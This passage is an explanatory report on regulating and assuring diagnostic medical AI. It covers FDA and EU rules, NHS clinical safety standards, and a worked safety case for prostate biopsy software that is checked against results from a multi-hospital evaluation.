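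This matches the threshold rule, which needs a weight for the harm of each type of error. But the FDA has not proposed a ratio between the two weights, or a way for a maker to justify one. In the earlier example of two chatbots, the more cautious one sent about ten more people to hospital needlessly for each extra emergency it found. Companies might disagree about whether that is acceptable, and an FDA reviewer would have no stated basis for preferring either view. If the FDA asked each maker to declare its ratio, reviewers could at least compare products and check whether the maker had chosen a different ratio for patients whom a missed diagnosis would hurt more.

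### Less certainty before release, more checking afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about some devices and rely more on monitoring them after release. It describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmark tests periodically, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

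Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also argues that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. The firm sells help with this kind of testing, but its point that a study tests only one version is sound. Evidence from the older version of Lunit's software could not have revealed that an update would make an existing tuberculosis threshold unsuitable.

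Whether monitoring can replace earlier evidence depends on how quickly it detects errors. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 users of a chatbot have an emergency, and that an update doubles the share of emergencies it misses, from 5% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, clinicians would need to review at least 150 emergencies, which means reading about 7,500 conversations. If the chatbot advised a million people a month, it would miss 1,000 more emergencies each month until somebody noticed. Reviewers could save time by reading only conversations that mention warning signs, but they would overlook emergencies that users had described badly.

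A review of inputs and outputs may not be enough for software that discharges people. A dermatologist who looks at the same photograph as DERM may miss the same melanoma, and the error may appear only when the patient is diagnosed months later. The FDA would need to make such a product's release conditional on following up the patients it cleared, because repeating the benchmark would not find the cancers missed among them.

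Lenz doubts that the FDA would use the exchange much. The agency's guidance on benefit and risk already accepts that data gathered after release can settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. She also points out that US quality rules require makers to recheck a device after they change its design, but a generative product's performance may drift without a deliberate change.

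### Responses from manufacturers, hospitals and doctors

More than 500 people and organisations commented, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The main business response was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports using two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs. It opposes using them to assign a device's class or route to market, which existing law already determines.

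The Chamber's main complaint is that makers and reviewers could not place products on the grid consistently. It asks for objective criteria, with worked examples, that count the harm from both needless and missed referrals. It also wants requirements to rise gradually, because if a small difference in a product's description led to much heavier requirements, companies would design products to avoid those requirements instead of to address the risk.

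Two of the Chamber's other objections are less convincing. It doesn't want the FDA to presume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it, arguing that a tool which prepares someone for a future appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change in medication. That is true, but the second axis already separates those two tools, and a patient is less likely than a doctor to recognise the same wrong advice. The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks, because a general label could imply human-like ability. The FDA's elements are already mostly tests of specific tasks, so this is largely a dispute about what a maker may claim after passing them.

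Hospitals and doctors have focused on who should be responsible for safety and performance. Provider groups asked the FDA to assign that responsibility to technology companies, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on 19 October (AHA News, 2026, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*).

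The American Medical Association supports risk-based oversight. On 9 November 2026 its members adopted a policy that vendors should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also seeks legal protection for doctors who decline to follow an AI's recommendation. A doctor who fears being sued for overruling a flag will follow more false alarms, so the software's threshold influences care more than its designers intended.

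MedTech Dive reports that, in response to an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. Any arrangement will need both companies and hospitals, because companies know when their models have changed and hospitals know which patients were later found to have cancer. If hospitals have no duty to share outcomes, the monitoring that is supposed to make up for having less evidence before release may not happen.

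Congress may change the rules before the FDA does. A draft Senate bill, the PATIENT AI Act, would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The committee accepted comments on the draft until 1 December.

### Two European laws for the same software

Most diagnostic AI in the European Union comes under two laws. One is the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021 and has a companion regulation for tests on samples such as blood. Software that provides information for diagnosis is at least Class IIa. It rises to Class IIb if a decision based on it could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an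 independent organisation that a national government has authorised to check devices.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that a notified body must assess. This covers nearly all the products in the earlier cases that makers could sell in Europe. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of its assessment of the device, so the maker does not need a separate approval.

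| Subject | Device rules | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Reduce risks as far as possible and weigh the remainder against the benefits | Test against measures and probabilistic thresholds fixed beforehand, and consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups |
| Human oversight | Safe design, with clear instructions and training for users | Enable staff to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, overrule it and stop it |
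| Accuracy | Prove the claimed performance by clinical evaluation | State accuracy in the instructions, including for specific groups where appropriate |
| Later changes | Involve the notified body in significant changes | Repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless the first assessment covered the change |

The AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risk, its autonomy and the setting, so a person need not check every decision. Software such as DERM could therefore discharge patients alone and still comply if trained staff could monitor it, overrule it and switch it off, although staff can overrule only the decisions they see.

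The AI Act's requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU's 2026 amendments delayed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems for triaging emergency patients are on a separate list of high-risk uses, for which the amendments moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A product already on sale when the requirements take effect must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. This gives makers a reason to keep an older model unchanged, even when a safer threshold or better model is available.

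In December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the products directly subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. The change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

### A lower threshold for high-risk patients

A scan-reading system might flag most people at a score of 0.5 and people on chemotherapy at 0.3. If the maker builds in both cutoffs from the start, the FDA or a European notified body reviews them as part of the product and doesn't treat the system as a special kind of device.

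When a patient starts chemotherapy, the cutoff for that patient drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The device has not changed, so this does not trigger a new review. The evidence before release therefore has to cover patients who are on chemotherapy and patients who are not.

| What happens | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The maker includes two cutoffs from the start | The FDA reviews the performance of both | The notified body reviews both, and under the AI Act the instructions should give accuracy for specific groups where appropriate |
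| The maker lowers one cutoff after release | A new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | The notified body's involvement if the change is significant, and under the AI Act a new assessment if it is a substantial modification that the first one did not cover |
| The maker retrains the model after release | The same test as for a cutoff, and the plan must specify how the maker retrains and checks the model | The same, plus measures against feedback loops under the AI Act |

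European law will be more explicit about the data behind the two cutoffs. The AI Act requires the maker to use data that represent the people the system is meant to be used on, and to look for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination. A company that set a higher tuberculosis threshold for women would have to examine whether women really had less disease or the sputum test had missed more of their cases. The FDA can ask the same question in a review, but its discussion paper presents it only as one possible element of a benchmark.

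In Europe, a hospital that sets its own threshold can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The device rules allow for this when anyone modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance, and the AI Act has a similar rule for substantial modifications. A hospital can choose within a range of settings that the maker has certified. Without such a range, a radiology department that lowered the cutoff for outpatients, as Rudolph and colleagues did in their Munich study, could become responsible for the whole product. Makers can prevent this by certifying a range and supplying a method for choosing within it, as the WHO's toolkit does for tuberculosis programmes.

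Neither the FDA's proposals nor European law specifies how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case, or how many high-risk patients a test must include. A company could comply with both after testing its lower cutoff on very few chemotherapy patients, if the reviewer accepted its reasons.

### A system that learns after release

Both systems allow a device to learn if the maker has described the learning in advance. An American plan would specify what new data the model may use, how the maker retrains it and what tests each version must pass. The European exemption for changes foreseen in the first assessment works similarly, and the AI Act mentions systems that continue to learn.

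Describing changes in advance works better for a sepsis model that a hospital retunes every year than for a chatbot whose prompt, sources and underlying model all change. Hall Render notes that the FDA recognises how hard it is to specify such changes beforehand. The agency asks whether makers could instead rerun the original benchmark after each change and compare the results. This would be a useful check, but a benchmark would probably include few patients from any one high-risk group, so a new version could match the old overall score while doing worse for those patients.

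The AI Act also addresses the problem of useful alerts distorting the data used to retrain a model. Makers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the data for later versions. A clear example would be a sepsis model retrained on patients whose illness its own alerts had prevented. In the United States, a reviewer could require the same precaution in the part of the plan that covers data, but only if the maker raised the issue or the reviewer thought of it.

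Sometimes a company other than the device maker changes the model. AI Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had several releases, and a new release could move the boundary between a yellow and a red alert even if Penda didn't change its prompt. The FDA would hold the device maker responsible for the finished product. It suggests that a model's developer could voluntarily file confidential details with the agency, such as known weaknesses and commitments to give notice of updates, which device makers could cite in their applications. The AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to the companies that build on them. Under either arrangement, the device maker would still have to rerun its own tests after an update to find out whether high-risk patients were getting different advice.

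## A safety case for prostate biopsy software in the NHS

A regulator's approval allows a company to sell diagnostic software, but the hospital that buys it has to make it work with its own computers, staff and patients. In England, the NHS expects both the maker and the hospital to write a safety case. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) sets one out for software that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. This software applies the same rule to every sample, whatever the patient's risk. A system that adjusts to risk would need a longer safety argument.

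### Claims, argument, evidence and context

Suppose a hospital claims that its software rarely misses cancer. The evidence might be a test in which the software caught 290 of 300 cancers. The argument is the reason the test supports the claim, for example that the samples came from the hospital's own patients and scanners. The context is the setting in which the claim holds, such as specialists checking every sample. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the test result is still true, but it supports the claim less strongly.

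Jia and colleagues draw their argument as a tree, using a system of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim at the top divides into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support. A diamond under a claim marks a part that the team still has to develop.

### Two NHS standards

DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. Both standards require a hazard log, which lists the ways a system could harm patients, with the causes, risk and controls for each. The safety case argues that the remaining risks are acceptable. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and signs off the system before anyone uses it.

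NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) calls the standards mandatory. But the law only requires health bodies to "have regard to" the current versions, although recent legislation allows future versions to bind them and their software suppliers, according to NHS England's background document.

The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. NHS England consulted on revising them from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Its 41 questions included whether the standards should cover medical devices at all and whether low-risk products should face fewer requirements. In 11 focus groups held beforehand, participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory, but said they did not deal adequately with AI and that checks on compliance were too weak. The consultation's question about AI concerns only the guidance that accompanies the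 standards. NHS England says changes to the requirements themselves will probably come from answers to a different part of the questionnaire, so the revision may add guidance on AI without adding requirements for it.

In *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, Khozam (2025), a pharmacist at a London hospital trust, argues that the standards suit only software with fixed logic. Khozam says they assume that a system behaves consistently, that testing reveals all the risks and that conditions in use match those in testing. The prostate software meets the first assumption, because its algorithm stays fixed after release. It doesn't meet the other two, because nobody can list in advance every kind of tissue it will misread, and each hospital prepares its samples differently. A chatbot that can answer the same question in two ways meets none of the three.

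*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations of the model's output to the existing documents, such as a ranking of the measurements that most influenced a sepsis score. This could reveal a hazard, such as a score that rises because a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. But an explanation can look sensible even when the model's answer is wrong, so hospitals would still have to count the model's errors.

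### The software and its place in the workflow

To diagnose prostate cancer, a doctor takes thin cores of tissue with a needle. A laboratory slices and stains them, and a pathologist examines the slides. If there is cancer, the pathologist also grades how abnormal it looks, from Grade Group 1 (least aggressive) to 5. The grade influences whether the patient has treatment or only regular monitoring, known as active surveillance. Pathologists often disagree about the grade.

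The American company Paige makes the software, the Paige Prostate Suite. One module labels each scanned slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the single spot most likely to be cancer and shows a map that fades out the tissue it classifies as harmless. Another module then grades and measures the cancer. The pathologist sees these results only after clicking an "AI button" and makes the final diagnosis.

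Jia and colleagues give several reasons why approval doesn't show that the software is safe in a particular hospital. The three NHS hospital trusts that tried it each connected it to their records differently. The hospital in the safety case would not share patients' identities with Paige's system, so the hospital's own software removed them before sending the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards. A matching error could give one man's result to another. The hospital's IT staff reduced this risk by creating a separate link for each patient.

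### Eight hazards

A team of clinicians, AI specialists and safety engineers followed the information through the workflow and asked at each step what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, late or wrong. They rated how likely each problem was before a pathologist could correct it, and how serious the result could be.

| What could go wrong | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
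| It flags a slide that has no cancer | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| On a cancerous slide, it marks a harmless spot as the most suspicious | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Its map leaves out part of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Its map includes harmless tissue as well as the cancer | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Its map shows only harmless tissue on a cancerous slide | Low | Minor | Minor |
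| Its grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| The result is late or missing | Low | Negligible | Minor |

"Significant" means death or permanent harm. A missed cancer is still rated only a moderate risk because the team considered it unlikely. Missing cancer on one slide is also often harmless, because the pathologist may find it on another of the patient's slides. The team's rules require action on any major risk, but no hazard received that rating.

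Jia and colleagues conclude that their analysis found new hazards that developers could not have identified, which is partly true. The risk of mixing up patients in this way came from the hospital's own privacy rule. But the hazards involving maps and grades are more precise versions of a hazard already in Paige's log, wrong grading or measurement. The extra detail is still useful, because staff can more easily watch for a map that includes harmless tissue when two cores lie close together than for "wrong grading".

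The severity rating for marking the wrong spot is harder to accept. In an earlier study, a pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer, then changed the diagnosis to benign after seeing that the software had marked a harmless spot. Jia and colleagues rate the severity as negligible because the software now also shows the map and they saw no such harm in the hospital. They accept that they would have to raise the rating if pathologists began to search the rest of the slide less carefully.

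### The argument, and the missing evidence

The main claim is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of using the software. The team splits this into four claims, about missed cancers, false flags, partly wrong results and late results. It then splits each of these by cause, since a false flag, for example, could come from the model or from a mix-up between patients. At the lowest level, the team claims that specific controls deal with each cause.

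The controls against missed cancers are Paige's testing, training for pathologists, the instruction that the pathologist makes the final decision, and immunohistochemistry, an extra stain that helps to distinguish cancer from harmless tissue. All of these except Paige's testing depend on the pathologist. If pathologists come to trust the software too much, they may check its results less carefully and order fewer stains, which would weaken several controls at once.

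Every claim at the lowest level has a diamond under it, which marks it as not yet backed by evidence. Jia and colleagues expected the evidence to come from the wider evaluation and from the hospital's safety team. The published document therefore sets out what the hospital would have to prove, without the evidence to prove it.

The monitoring is also still only planned. Jia and colleagues want software to detect changes in the slides or a decline in accuracy, and staff to count hazards of each type and record why they disagreed with the AI. Regular audits would compare the pathologists' diagnoses with the software's. Jia and colleagues don't say how many errors would make a hospital stop using the software. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, a national commission has recommended that British regulation rely less on initial approval and more on monitoring of this kind.

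### What happened when pathologists used it

The wider evaluation was Articulate Pro, a study at hospital trusts in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them read with AI. Specialist pathologists first reported 564 cases without the software. After a short pilot, they reported 386 cases at two of the trusts, recording a diagnosis before they looked at the AI's result. If the diagnosis and the AI's result differed in an important way, the pathologist ordered a stain or asked a colleague. In the last phase, which covered 604 cases, pathologists could look at the AI's result at any time.

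In the two-step phase, 21 of 386 reports changed (5.4%), and five of the changes could have affected the patient's care. Nineteen were changes of grade, made after the software prompted a second opinion. The final grade matched the software's in nine of these, and in the other ten it matched neither the software's nor the pathologist's original grade. In two cases, the software suggested a higher grade than the pathologist, and the second opinion settled on a lower one. Second opinions on a random sample of cases might also have changed some reports, because pathologists often disagree about grades, but the study did not test this.

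The other two changes were from benign to cancer and from benign to "atypical small acinar proliferation", a small area that is suspicious but not conclusive. In the cancer case, the pathologist had already seen the spot and thought it was probably harmless. Without the software, they would have ordered a stain to check, but they waited for the AI because they expected it to flag the spot, which it did. The change is therefore credited to the software, although the pathologist would probably have found the cancer anyway. If the software had not flagged the spot, the pathologist might have skipped the stain.

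In the last phase, the share of patients for whom pathologists ordered extra stains fell from 38.9% to 24.1% at one trust, from 25.7% to 14.0% at another and from 40.0% to 20.7% at the third. Reports were ready about 30 hours sooner at the first trust, with no statistically significant change at the other two. Using fewer stains saves money and time, but the safety case lists extra staining as a control against missed cancers and false flags. Pathologists diagnosed cancer in similar shares of patients before and after, which is mildly reassuring, but this comparison can't reveal a handful of missed cancers.

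### Which claims the results support

The two-step phase gives the best evidence on the software's errors, because the pathologists recorded a diagnosis before seeing its results. In the last phase, the software was judged against the diagnosis of a pathologist who could see its result, so if it missed a cancer and the pathologist agreed with it, the case would count as a success.

| Claim in the safety case | What Articulate Pro found | How far this supports the claim |
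|---|---|---|
| Controls deal with missed cancers | In the two-step phase, the software missed 2 of 293 cancers and 9 of 28 inconclusive cases | Well for clear cancers, poorly for inconclusive cases |
| Controls deal with false flags | It flagged 22 of 65 benign cases in the two-step phase and 13 of 127 in the last phase | Weakly, because nobody measured how many flags misled a pathologist |
| Each result goes to the right patient | No count of mix-ups | Untested |
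| Controls deal with partly wrong results | Its grade differed from the pathologist's in 114 of 281 cancers, and there is no count of wrong spots or maps | Weakly for grades, untested for the rest |
| Controls deal with late or missing results | The study excluded 14 cases because of problems with the AI system | Partly, because the researchers did not record technical faults systematically |

The safety case may underrate the risk of false flags. The team rated their probability as "low", meaning rare or remote, but the software flagged a third of benign cases in the two-step phase. The rate per slide is lower, perhaps 4%, because a patient has eight or nine slides on average and one flagged slide is enough to flag the whole case. It is unclear from the team's scale whether "rare" means per slide or per patient. If the probability is "medium", the risk becomes major under the team's rules,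 and the hospital would have to do more to reduce it.

The rating for grades has the same problem. The software's grade differed from the pathologist's in 41% of cancers, which fits the team's definition of "high" probability better than "medium", and a "high" rating would again make the risk major. A major rating might overstate the danger, since pathologists also disagree with each other. The hospital could define the hazard more narrowly, for example as a difference of two or more Grade Groups, which happened in 26 of the 281 cancers.

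The results also give a reason to worry about overreliance. Eight of the 11 pathologists answered a survey at the end of the study. All eight were confident that a case without flags would be benign, or at most a non-cancerous change, and ranked this as the software's most useful result. Of the 54 cases without flags in the two-step phase, two were cancers and nine were inconclusive. The pathologists were specialists who had already recorded their own diagnosis, so they were well placed to catch these cases. A general pathologist who looks at the AI's results first might miss them.

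### AMLAS: an argument for the model itself

Jia and colleagues rely on Paige's own tests for evidence of the model's accuracy. A maker could organise such evidence with Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Each of its six stages produces part of a safety case. The right-hand column shows how they would apply to the earlier example of software with a cutoff of 0.5 for most patients and 0.3 for those on chemotherapy. It assumes that the software looks for pneumonia on chest scans.

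| Stage | What the developers have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | State what the component does, where it will work and what the wider system needs from it to be safe | It reads scans of hospital patients, including those on chemotherapy |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn those needs into measurable targets for performance and robustness | It catches 95% of pneumonias in patients on chemotherapy, on every type of scanner |
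| 3. Data management | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep separate sets for training and testing | Every set includes enough patients on chemotherapy |
| 4. Model learning | Justify the choice of model and show that it meets the targets in internal tests | They reject a model with a better average that misses more cases in these patients |
| 5. Model verification | Have people independent of the training team test the model on data that team has not seen | The testers report results for each cutoff |
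| 6. Model deployment | Show that the component still works inside the whole system, and that the system copes when it fails | A warning appears if the record doesn't say whether a patient is on chemotherapy |

Someone can complete all six stages and still know little about how staff will respond to the output. The hospital also needs a deployment safety case, like the one for the prostate software, to address this.

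### Four claims that a risk-adjusting system would add

The prostate safety case organises its argument by hazard and gives each hazard one rating for all patients. For a system that handles patients differently, that rating could be right on average but wrong for the patients in most danger. The four claims below are this report's inference from the earlier cases, and neither DCB0160 nor AMLAS lists them.

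**Patients are in the right band.** Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 patients in the pneumonia example are on chemotherapy, and 50 of those have pneumonia. The software catches 95% of pneumonias at a cutoff of 0.3 and 80% at 0.5. If every record is correct, it misses two or three of the 50. If one record in five leaves out the chemotherapy, the software applies the 0.5 cutoff to ten of the 50 and misses about four in total, so its sensitivity in patients on chemotherapy falls to 92%. But a test that grouped patients by their records would still find a sensitivity of 95% in one band and 80% in the other, because it would count those ten patients in the wrong band. The hospital would need to check a sample of records against another source, such as the pharmacy's list of patients given the drugs.

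**Errors are within a stated limit in each band.** The hospital should set the limit before the test and make it stricter where a miss does more harm. An average across all cases can mislead. In the two-step phase of Articulate Pro, the software flagged 96.6% of cases that were cancerous or inconclusive, but only 19 of the 28 inconclusive ones. If too few patients fall in a band for a large enough test, the hospital can send everyone in it to a doctor.

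**Staff behave safely in each band.** Readers may hurry through low-risk cases, or start to ignore flags after many false alarms. The hospital could add past scans with known disease to the low-risk pile and count how many the readers find, much as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. It should also check that staff know which cutoff applied to a patient, and check what they do when the software is unavailable.

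**The bands stay valid as patients change.** Before Articulate Pro began, the share of biopsies with a cancer diagnosis ranged from 55% to 76% at the three trusts. Suppose software catches 97% of cancers and clears 80% of benign cases. A patient with no flags then has about a 4% chance of cancer where 55% of biopsies are cancerous, and about an 11% chance where 76% are. This risk could shift at a hospital that changes which men it sends for biopsy, even with the same software. The safety case should therefore name the figures that staff will check, how often they will check them, the level that requires action and who must act. That action could be to return to full human review of the band until the hospital has set a new cutoff.

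These claims depend on each other. A low error rate in a band means little if patients are in the wrong band, and a cutoff that suited last year's patients may not suit this year's. Changing a cutoff can also change how staff respond, so the hospital would have to check that again.

### Paperwork and fixed conclusions

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise that missed key dangers and left many hazards unresolved. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

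Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that the safety case format itself encourages confirmation bias, because a team that sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The prostate safety case is open to this criticism. Its main claim is that the controls are sufficient, its team found every risk acceptable, and two of its seven authors had worked for Paige.

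Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases kept, but shorter and written by the people who operate the system. Defenders of safety cases can also point out that a structured argument makes gaps easier to see. The diamonds in the prostate case show that evidence is missing, whereas a certificate or a completed checklist would not. That helps only if somebody with the power to delay the software reads the document, and participants in NHS England's focus groups doubted that current checks on compliance were strong enough.

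A hospital can reduce the bias by writing down beforehand what result would make each claim false, and by asking someone with no stake in the project to look for it. For example, the prostate team could have decided to stop rating false flags as rare if the software flagged more than one benign patient in 20. The team would then have had to change the rating after Articulate Pro's results.
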